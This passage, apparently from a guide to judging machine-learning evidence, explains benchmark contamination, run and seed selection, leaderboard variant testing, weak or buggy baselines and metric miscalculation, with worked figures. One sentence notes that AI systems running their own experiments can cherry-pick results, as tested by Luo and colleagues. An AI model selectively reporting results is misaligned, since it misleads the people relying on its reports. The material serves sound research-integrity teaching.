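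They also propose a mechanism by which even random rewards tend to make a memorised answer more likely. The training algorithm limits how far one update can change a word's probability, here to between 80% and 120% of its previous value. If the model already gives the next word of a memorised answer a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit can restrain only decreases.

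The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is stronger than the evidence that this explains the whole effect. Unlike MATH-500, the new problems are pure arithmetic, and their rewards gave partial credit for near misses. Part of the original gain also came from the Qwen models learning the chat format, which had lowered their scores before training.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) found both contamination and faulty tests, each through a separate investigation.

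To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the original fix and had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. A judge model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifying number, Gemini recalled the corrected code for validating usernames. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the value of *c* in the formula is unknown.

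To audit the tests, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected correct fixes. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description, and another 5.1% had other faults. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for a model, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, were found to be faulty, and there may be more among the unaudited tasks.

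Contamination can help a model pass faulty tests that would otherwise lower its score. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 had memorized from the project's release notes that a later version introduced the parameter. A programmer without that information could write a working fix and still fail the tests. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without such information, the highest score possible without contamination would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains might come largely from better recall of training data.

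OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But SWE-bench Pro still has broken tasks, which OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, estimated at about 30% of the total.

### When the training data are closed

Without the training data, a reviewer can sometimes show that a model has seen a benchmark but can't show that it hasn't. Statistical detection doesn't yet change this. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%. One method needs a comparison set that closely resembles the benchmark and that the model has certainly not seen, and it gave false alarms when the set differed from the benchmark. Another gave similar scores to a benchmark's training and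 test questions, which is a serious limitation because developers may legitimately train on the training questions.

A newer method needs only the model's output. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the next word of a passage, with and without other passages from the same dataset placed before it. The extra text usually helps if the material is unfamiliar and tends to interfere if the model has memorised it. On 11 open models, the method separated datasets that the model had seen from newer ones with an AUC of 0.95, although some of that separation may reflect differences between older and newer text. Lau and colleagues call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

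If a model recites test questions and their answers, a reviewer can conclude that it has seen some of them. A drop on new questions of matched difficulty is evidence that the score is inflated, and roughly by how much. Without either kind of evidence, the contamination status is unknown, and Angulo and colleagues recommend that papers say so. The reviewer can still ask the authors when the benchmark appeared, when the model's training data end, and how the model does on later questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a result in which GPT-4 solved all of a set of ten CodeForces problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems are few, and the newer ones may have been harder, but the result needed an explanation.

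How much contamination matters depends on the paper's claim. Suppose a paper compares two ways of prompting the same model, with true accuracies of 50% and 60%. If a fifth of the questions are contaminated and the model gets all of those right either way, the observed scores are 60% and 68%. Both are too high, but the better prompt still leads, by eight points instead of ten. Contamination can create a false advantage when one method is better at drawing out memorised answers, which is what Wu and colleagues believe the random rewards did.

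## How much can be gained by choosing among seeds and runs?

A team can get a misleading result even when its data are free of leakage and contamination. Suppose the email team's new classifier is exactly as good as the baseline. The team trains it with ten different seeds, gets slightly different scores and publishes the highest. One run did reach that score, but the paper overstates what the method usually achieves. If the team ran the baseline only once, the new method will probably score higher by chance alone.

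### Where the variation comes from

The starting values, the order of the training examples, and the split into training and test data are usually all random. A language model's answers also vary after training because it normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Different hardware can also round numbers slightly differently, which can change one word of an answer and everything after it.

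Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the variance from several of these sources on five tasks. They varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each. The choice of examples for training and testing produced the most variance. Starting values generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. A team that picks the best result from several data splits can therefore gain more by chance than one that varies only the starting values.

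Fixing the seed removes most of this variation. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator built to behave identically every time. Its learning curves coincided across five training runs with the same seed but spread widely across five runs with different seeds. Most systems are less exact. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which presents a question-answering method, repeating a run with the same seed moved the average score by 0.1 points, while changing the seed for the training data gave a standard deviation of 0.54 points. Changing the hardware can have a much larger effect. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and saw accuracy vary by up to 8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

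### The expected best run

Suppose a method's scores follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ. If a team makes n independent runs and keeps the best, then:

expected best score = μ + σ · c(n)

Here c(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Very high scores are rare, so the first ten runs add more than the next forty. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal distribution fitted the variation in their experiments well.

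Suppose both email classifiers have an average accuracy of 88% with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs of the new classifier will average 89.5%, so its expected lead over a single baseline run is about 1.5 points, even though there is no true difference. The new classifier will come out ahead ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest. With a standard deviation of two points, the expected lead would be 3.1 points, enough to account for the 91% against 88% in the team's paper.

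If the team also took the best of ten baseline runs, the expected gap would return to zero, although both scores would be too high. If one method's scores varied more between runs, that method would still gain more. Tuning the new method more than the baseline also favors the new method, because its score is then the best of more attempts.

Picking a good run is sometimes legitimate. If the ten classifiers really differ in quality, the team can use the validation data to choose one, and the test score is then a fair estimate for that classifier. But that score doesn't show that the method beats another method whose runs nobody selected. If the scores differ only because a language model samples its answers, every run uses the same model, and the best score is higher only by luck.

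### How large the spread is

The problem became well known in reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value is hard to interpret because it is an average over the whole of training, but the experiment does show that averaging five runs may not be enough. Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven earlier papers had reported. Two of those papers had openly selected their runs, one reporting its "top-5" and the other its "top-2, top-3".

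Bouthillier and colleagues later simulated a researcher who accepts a new method if it leads by about 2σ, a typical published margin. With one run of each method, the researcher wrongly accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were clearly better. If the new method gets the best of ten runs, it leads by 2σ in about a third of comparisons between equal methods.

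Small tests have made the problem worse for language models. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. In their later runs under standard conditions, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was mostly between 3 and 7 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The best of ten evaluations of that model would average about 36%, close to the 37.0% average of DeepScaleR, which other researchers made by training the same model further. DeepScaleR was the only descendant of the model that showed robust gains across the benchmarks.

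The three OpenRS models also descend from it, and their developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten seeds, the OpenRS models got 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, and none improved significantly on the original. Differences in hardware, prompts or settings may explain more of the discrepancy than any lucky choice of run, because the OpenRS developers had already averaged 32 answers per problem.

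Larger tests and other kinds of training can give much steadier scores. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds and found little variation, especially in the larger model. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times with random word choice switched off. The table applies the formula to some of these spreads.

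| Source and setting | Standard deviation, in points | Expected gain from reporting the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues: small reasoning model, AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Same model, MATH-500 (500 problems) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*: training a 7B coding model | 0.7–1.0 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Same training, 32B model | up to 0.5 | up to 0.8 |
| *LODESTAR*: new training-data seed | 0.54 | 0.8 |
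| *VANTAGE-Bench*: pointing at objects in images | 0.42 | 0.6 |

Apart from the AIME figure, each of these estimates comes from only three runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

A small spread across seeds doesn't make a score precise either. *VANTAGE-Bench* points out that rerunning a model on the same questions doesn't measure how much the score would change with different questions, which is usually the larger uncertainty. For the email classifier, an accuracy of 88% on 2,000 emails has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of emails alone.

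Large models aren't always stable across seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Scores differed more between seeds than after any change to the data or training recipe, although all three models reasoned entirely in Greek. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), training a model on its own majority-vote answers changed its accuracy by +4.0 points with one seed, −2.8 with another and −1.0 with a third. The average change was almost zero, but a paper that used only the first seed could have reported a clear improvement. Another training method in the same experiment gained 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed, so any single run would have led to the right conclusion.

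### Private tests on a leaderboard

Companies can also choose among versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. A company could test variants anonymously and publish only the score of the one it released.

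Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can keep the better of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

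The larger dispute is about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and gave a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena answered that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a σ of about 65, 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27, and 11 points from 50 variants requires only about 5. The intervals around the two identical entries were roughly ±21 points, which suggests a σ of about 10 if they are 95% intervals. At that σ, the best of 27 identical entries would gain about 20 points.

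Real variants also differ in quality, and LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. New votes after the release gradually remove the lucky part of the score, but the developer keeps the advantage of having chosen the version that Arena's voters prefer. Singh and colleagues object that developers did not share this advantage equally. They observed no private tests by academic laboratories, and in their simulation a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several variants. LMArena replies that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

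Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still lets developers test multiple variants privately and shares the results only with them. If a model was tested privately before its release, LMArena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Because the private scores remain unpublished, outsiders still can't tell how many attempts a developer made.

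### Other choices made after the results are in

During training, a team usually saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Scoring them all on the test set and reporting the best is also leakage. It raises the reported score much as choosing among seeds does, but usually by less, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. In reinforcement learning, papers sometimes report the highest score reached during training. When Henderson and colleagues ran one version of a standard algorithm on the running robot, the average return (total reward) was 3,576 and the maximum was 5,197, or 45% higher. With another version of the same algorithm, the average and maximum were identical.

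Dropping failed runs can distort an average more than the formula suggests, because failures often lie far outside the normal range. Suppose eight runs of the email classifier score 90% and two collapse to 50%. The average is 82%, but a team that leaves out the two failed runs reports 90%. The team may have a good reason to drop a run, such as a computer crash, but it should decide beforehand what counts as a failure and apply the same rule to the baseline. Even when no run collapses, averaging only the best three of ten runs raises the result by about 1.07σ.

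The choice of tasks can reverse a conclusion. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm DDPG had the highest average return of four algorithms on the running robot, with 5,037 against 3,888 for the next best. On a hopping robot it came last, with 1,632 against 2,965 for the best. A paper that tested both robots and reported only the first would contain no false numbers. If two equally good methods were each run once on ten tasks, the new method's largest lead would average about 2.2σ. This is more than it would gain from picking the best of ten seeds, because the baseline's scores vary too.

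None of this requires intent to deceive. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who select and report seeds may unknowingly run into the multiple-comparisons problem, in which a search through many results turns up an impressive one by chance. Someone who changes a program after every disappointing run and stops after a good one may never think of the earlier runs as part of the experiment. AI systems that run their own experiments can select results in the same way, and Luo and colleagues tested some for it.

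### What would expose it

A reviewer can rarely prove from a paper that its results were selected from a larger set of seeds or runs, because every number in it may be true and omitting the other runs creates no contradiction. A reviewer has reason to ask about other runs when a paper reports one seed and no measure of spread, but many honest papers also report results this way.

If the spread between runs is known from other work, the reviewer can at least check whether the claimed improvement exceeds it. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses a threshold of 2.77σ for comparing two single runs, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 times that. The study estimated σ from only six runs and reports its results as accurate only to an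 order of magnitude. The threshold also assumes that nobody selected the runs. If two methods are equally good, the new one will beat the old one by more than the threshold in about 2.5% of comparisons without selection, but in about 14% if its score is the best of ten runs.

Rerunning the code with the published seed can't show whether the score was lucky, because a perfectly reproducible program will return the same score. The reviewer needs new seeds, and even these give only weak evidence of whether the authors selected their best run. If the published score came from one unselected run, three new runs will all score lower 25% of the time. If it was the best of ten runs, all three will score lower 77% of the time. With 19 new runs, these probabilities are 5% and 34%. The average of the new runs is more useful because it shows whether the improvement is real, however the published run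 was chosen.

To establish what a team did, a reviewer needs the full run logs, including failed and abandoned runs. Authors can leave runs out of a log they compile themselves, so records that a computing cluster keeps automatically are better evidence. A team can also preregister the seeds, the number of runs, the tasks and the rule for choosing a checkpoint before any results exist, but this offers less protection if the team has already tried those seeds privately.

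Authors can also report enough to make selection less likely. *LODESTAR* lists the scores for all three seeds (0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390) and always uses the checkpoint from the final training step. It uses the middle run for its statistical tests. The best seed scored only half a point above the average, while the method's reported gain was 1.9 points. Readers still have to trust that no other seeds were run.

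## How do weak or buggy baselines favour a new method?

A weak baseline can make a new method look better than an older one even when the new method's score is accurate, whereas leakage, contamination and lucky runs inflate that score. Suppose the new email classifier really gets 91% of unseen emails right, averaged over many seeds. The claim that it beats the older classifier could still be false, because a fair version of the baseline might also get 91% rather than the reported 88%.

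This can happen in four ways. The team might compare its classifier with an outdated method when a better one is available. It might choose a good baseline but tune it less than its own classifier. It might give the new classifier more training emails or a larger network, then credit the method with the gain from those extra resources. Or the baseline's code might have a bug that the new classifier's code doesn't, such as discarding everything after the first line of each email. In all four cases, a reviewer who examines only the new classifier will find nothing wrong.

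### Fifty configurations against five

Before training, a team chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A configuration is one set of these choices. Tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the one that does best on the validation data.

Suppose the two email classifiers are equally good, in the sense that their accuracy across configurations follows the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of two points. The team tries 50 configurations of the new classifier and five of the baseline. By the formula for the expected best of n draws:

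expected gap = σ · [c(50) − c(5)] = 2 × (2.25 − 1.16) ≈ 2.2 points

The new classifier will come out ahead in 50 of every 55 such comparisons, or 91%, although neither method is better.

If the configurations really differ in quality, the new classifier will still lead on new emails and with new seeds, whereas a lead due to a lucky seed would disappear when someone reran the program. The remedy is to tune the baseline more. Trying 20 configurations for the baseline reduces the expected gap to about 0.8 points, and trying 50 eliminates it.

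Untuned baselines are common, but a gain over one can still be real. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific models. The original papers had tuned ten of its 20 baselines and used fixed settings for the other ten. When the agent could only tune settings, it achieved a small fraction of the gains it made when it could also change the models, so most of the improvement did not come from tuning.

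### Old methods, properly tuned

Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for this task. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. For those seven, they kept each paper's evaluation procedure and best settings, then added simple baselines, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had liked, and tried 35 configurations of each baseline.

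The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh clearly outperformed them but did not outperform a well-tuned linear model from 2011. On one dataset, a network called CMN put the right item among its top five suggestions for 42% of users, while using the same list of the most popular items for everyone did so for 54%. The CMN paper had not included that baseline. The popularity list did far worse than CMN on the paper's other two datasets, so a baseline's strength can depend on the dataset.

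In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks. Several researchers had used an earlier network, NCF, as their state-of-the-art baseline, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear model beat it on another. A new network could therefore beat NCF without improving on much older methods.

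*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found several of the four problems in metric learning, which trains a model to represent similar images by nearby points and is useful for image search. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. One widely cited paper used a newer network, ResNet50, while its competitors used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 was already eight to ten points more accurate than GoogleNet on three standard datasets.

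The contrastive loss also had an undeserved poor reputation. Its low scores seem to come partly from a 2016 implementation that used only one pair of images for every two images in a batch. From a batch of 32 images, it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of reimplementing the method.

Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods on the same network, giving each 50 rounds of tuning and ten final runs. The contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, had the highest accuracy at finding a correct first match on a set of bird photographs, at 68.1%. On the other two datasets it trailed the best method by 3.7 and 3.1 points. Methods had improved somewhat since 2006, but far less than the papers claimed.

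### Solvers for fluid equations

The equations that describe moving fluids rarely have exact solutions, so engineers use programs called solvers to approximate them, usually on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers hope neural networks can produce good approximations faster.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for papers that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's. Of the 76 that claimed to outperform the solver, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. In 25 of those, the solver was inefficient for the problem. In the other 35, the only confirmed fault was that the two methods were compared at different accuracies, although in seven of them the solver was probably inefficient too. Typically, the paper compared the speed of a network that gave rough answers with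 that of the very accurate solver that had generated its training data. The solver could have finished much sooner on a coarser grid.

McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, and the baseline won seven. The most cited of the ten papers had reported that its network, the Fourier neural operator, was up to 1,000 times faster than traditional solvers. In the rerun, it was about seven times faster at equal accuracy, with the advantage of running on a GPU while the solver ran on a laptop CPU. Another network, DeepONet, was reported to be 24 times faster than its baseline but was ten times slower than the stronger one. The ten cases were mostly prominent papers on simple geometries, so the share of reversals may not hold across the whole field.

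Even a fair speed comparison leaves out the cost of generating data and training the network. If that cost is *C*, the solver takes *t* seconds per simulation and the network is *s* times faster, the network starts to save time after

N = C ÷ [t · (1 − 1/s)] simulations.

Suppose preparation takes 100 hours, the solver takes ten seconds per simulation and the network is seven times faster. The team must then run about 42,000 simulations to break even. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting *N* but did not count its absence as a fault.

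### Language models before and after training

When researchers train an existing language model further, the baseline is usually the same model before the extra training. Its score depends heavily on how they test it. A model that can solve a problem may still be marked wrong because the prompt doesn't suit it, its output hits the length limit, or the scoring program fails to read its answer. Further training can raise the score by fixing some of these problems without improving the model's reasoning.

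In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised the baselines in seven widely shared papers. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the developer's official figures or other standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower baseline scores. In several cases, the model's score after reinforcement learning was below the standardised score for the original model.

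One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, the paper behind the random-reward results for Qwen. It reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Random rewards added 21.4 points, for a final score of about 70.8%, which is only 6.5 points above the higher baseline. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, about 14 of which remain over that baseline. Graphcore Research also notes in its summary of the paper that the correction doesn't remove all of the gain.

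These subtractions combine scores from two different evaluation procedures. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a better procedure might raise the scores before and after training by the same 15 points, which would leave the original gains unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally go through the same evaluation, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers provided insufficient evidence for their claims, which is fairer than calling the claims false.

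Two of the criticised teams have published relevant results, though neither set is a point-by-point reply. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%. The paper acknowledges that much of the gain from its training came from fixing the format of answers, but reports a further improvement that prompting didn't easily reproduce.

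The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still gives the gain as 21.4 points. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Oertell and colleagues found no consistent benefit from random rewards in their experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares several explanations, including contamination, and describes the question as open.

### A silent bug in a shared library

A silent bug lets a program run normally and produce plausible but wrong numbers. If it weakens only the baseline, the new method appears to be an improvement. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that had affected several papers.

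The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. The papers proposed methods that mix the two, and reported that these beat both fine-tuning alone and the standard method.

Fine-tuning often needs more memory than a graphics processor has. The program therefore splits each batch of examples into pieces, works out how each piece should change the model, adds up these changes and updates the model once. In September 2024, an edit to DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use, introduced an error in one memory-saving mode that made each update use only the first piece's changes. Training still produced a working model, but one that had learned from only part of its data.

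A second bug was that the program averaged the pieces' average errors without weighting them by length, which gave words in short pieces too much influence. For example, if one piece has 100 words with an average error of 2.0 and another has 900 words with an average error of 1.0, the average over all 1,000 words is 1.1, but the program would get 1.5.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. The table gives the average score across six benchmarks.

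| Version of supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate program without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The mixed methods ran in software that didn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug lowered only the baselines. One mixed method, SRFT, had a weak baseline for a different reason. Its developers had used a learning rate one-tenth of that in the other papers. When Limozin and colleagues replaced SRFT's fine-tuning settings with those of the other papers, its lead over fine-tuning alone fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

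With correct fine-tuning, the two-stage method averaged 57.0 on mathematics, while the best of five mixed methods averaged 53.2. SRFT still scored higher on benchmarks outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues could not fully confirm how two of the five papers had trained their baselines. They add that a mixed method might still help a model that was first fine-tuned correctly.

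Earlier papers contained a warning sign, as they reported that Llama couldn't follow the full prompt and used a simplified one instead. After correct fine-tuning, Llama followed the full prompt without difficulty, so researchers may have mistaken a symptom of the bug for a limitation of the model. A reviewer with all of the authors' own code could still have missed the cause, because the faulty line was in a library that the code imported.

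### How to check a baseline

The easiest check is to compare the baseline's score with the one its developers published. If both scores come from the same test, a large drop needs an explanation. The LessWrong commenter initially found the 49% for Qwen believable because Qwen's developers had reported 55.4%, but that figure was for the full MATH benchmark, not the 500 problems in MATH-500. The check also fails if the published score is too low, as it was for the contrastive loss.

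A reviewer can also look for a stronger baseline elsewhere in the paper. Three of the fluid papers compared their method with a weak solver in the abstract and a better one in the results or appendix.

To judge whether the tuning was fair, the reviewer needs to know the number of configurations tried, the range of settings and the computing time for each method. Papers often leave this out for the baselines. If the baseline received less tuning, the authors can tune it further or show how both methods' best scores change with the number of configurations tried.

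Rerunning the comparison is the strongest check, especially with a separate implementation, because rerunning the original code can reproduce the bug. Reusing the original data split can likewise reproduce a flaw in the split. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the recommender network SpectralCF beat every baseline by a wide margin on the data split its developers had published. On random splits made as the paper described, it did no better than recommending the most popular items.

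### Why experts disagree

Experts who agree on the facts of a comparison can still disagree about whether it was fair, because they want to hold different things equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested Muon, a method for updating a model during training. With equal amounts of training data, Muon improved results on all four tasks. With equal training time, the ranking depended on model size and implementation details, among other things. A researcher who is short of data could reasonably choose the first comparison, and one who is short of computing time could choose the second.

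Identical conditions can also put one method at a disadvantage. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 images for every method, and one called FastAP did poorly on the bird photographs. With batches of 256, it caught up with the others.

Other disagreements come from specialist knowledge. McGreivy and Hakim emailed the researchers whose papers they had assessed and received 15 replies, covering 23 papers. Seven agreed with the assessment, six disagreed and two added information. McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings as a result. In one paper, on fluid simulation for real-time graphics, the researchers had left out a usually very efficient type of solver, arguing that it would be slower on graphics processors. McGreivy and Hakim found the argument plausible but could not tell whether it was correct, and they rated the baseline fair.

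## How do metrics come to be miscalculated or misreported?

Researchers can make mistakes when they turn a program's answers into a score, even if the data is clean, the runs are unselected and the baseline is well tuned. The scoring program may calculate the metric incorrectly, or calculate it differently for the new method and the baseline. It may also correctly calculate a metric that doesn't measure what the paper claims. Even if the score is right, the researchers may copy or describe it incorrectly in the paper.

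### One name, several scores

Machine translation researchers have long relied on BLEU, a metric that counts the runs of one to four words that a machine's translation shares with a human one. Before counting, a program has to split both texts into words, and programs differ in how they treat punctuation, hyphens and capital letters. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored one system's translations in 12 language directions using three common ways of splitting. The scores differed by about one point on average and by up to 1.8. From German to English, the same translations got 31.2 with one popular tool and 33.0 with the official script.

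Two scoring scripts can give the same system different scores, such as 31.2 and 33.0, without either score being wrong. But if a team copies a rival's 31.2 from an older paper and scores its own system with the official script, it could report a gain of 1.8 points even if the two systems are identical.

Other variants are plain mistakes. Many older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder. If the scoring program makes the same replacement in the human translation, it counts matching placeholders as correctly translated words. When Post did this for English to Finnish, the score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. He noticed the general problem partly because an early version of his own software altered the human translations and shifted his scores by half a point.

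Post also tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used. He couldn't tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that fetches the human translations itself, does all the splitting and prints a line recording every setting.

ROUGE, which compares machine-written summaries with human-written ones, has similar problems. Suppose the human summary reads "parcels arrived late" and the machine's reads "parcel arrives late". Only one word in three matches, but all three match if the program first reduces words to their stems. The effect on a whole test set is far smaller. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE and found that they routinely failed to report settings such as stemming. Many had also used software with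 bugs that produce incorrect scores.

The usual metric for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It measures how far apart a neural network's outputs for a set of real images are from its outputs for a set of generated ones, so lower is better. FID programs first resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels. A good resizing program blurs a large image slightly before shrinking it, but some widely used ones don't, which leaves jagged edges. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) shrank the same set of real photographs both ways and found an FID of 4.3 between the two versions, when it should have been close to zero.

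For faces from the image generator StyleGAN2, the FID was 2.98 when the same good program shrank both the real and the generated images, but 7.45 when a program without blurring shrank only the generated ones. This mismatch can happen when one team shares precomputed results for the real images and another team processes its own images with different software. Recent methods typically differed by less than one point on the same faces, so the choice of software could easily determine which method scored better.

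The file format in which generated images are saved can change their FID. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches stored as JPEGs, a format that discards some detail to save space. Saving the generated images as JPEGs too improved the FID from 4.00 to 3.48, although the generator was the same.

A reviewer can check scores like these by running the outputs through a reference implementation, a program that researchers in the field accept as the standard. SacreBLEU is the reference implementation for BLEU, and Parmar and colleagues released one for FID called clean-fid. A reviewer who has the paper's scoring code can also test it on a case with a known answer. For example, comparing a set of images with itself should give an FID of zero.

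### Reading a language model's answers

Language models have made scoring errors more likely because they answer in sentences, so a scoring program has to find the answer in the text before it can mark it. Suppose the correct answer to an arithmetic problem is 18, and the model writes "She has 18 eggs left after selling 3." A program that takes the last number as the answer will mark this wrong.

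*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much answer extraction can affect reported accuracy. It applies three extraction rules to the same saved answers from the model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 school arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number, 87.87% when it took only a number that followed the marker "####", and 54.59% when it looked for certain phrases or an equals sign.

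For *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) read the code of eight benchmarks that use multiple-choice questions about images, to see what each does when its scoring program can't find an answer in the model's response. Three benchmarks choose the option whose spelling is closest to the response, two choose an option at random, and one assumes "yes". Another uses a language model to look for the answer, then falls back on the closest spelling if that fails. Only one marks the response wrong.

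MMAD, one of the eight, gives a model a picture of an industrial part and a question, such as whether the part has a defect. In one case, a model replied, "The object is a nail." The scoring program scored this as closer to "Yes" than to "No" and marked it correct.

Hasan and Lwowski ran five models on MMAD's 1,670 questions and scored the saved responses under different rules. Three of the models nearly always answered with a letter, and their scores didn't change. The other two often described the picture instead:

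| Model | Accuracy if unreadable answers go to the closest option | Accuracy if unreadable answers count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 74.1% | 52.2% |

Pixtral failed to give a letter on 489 questions, and the closest-option rule marked about 354 of them correct.

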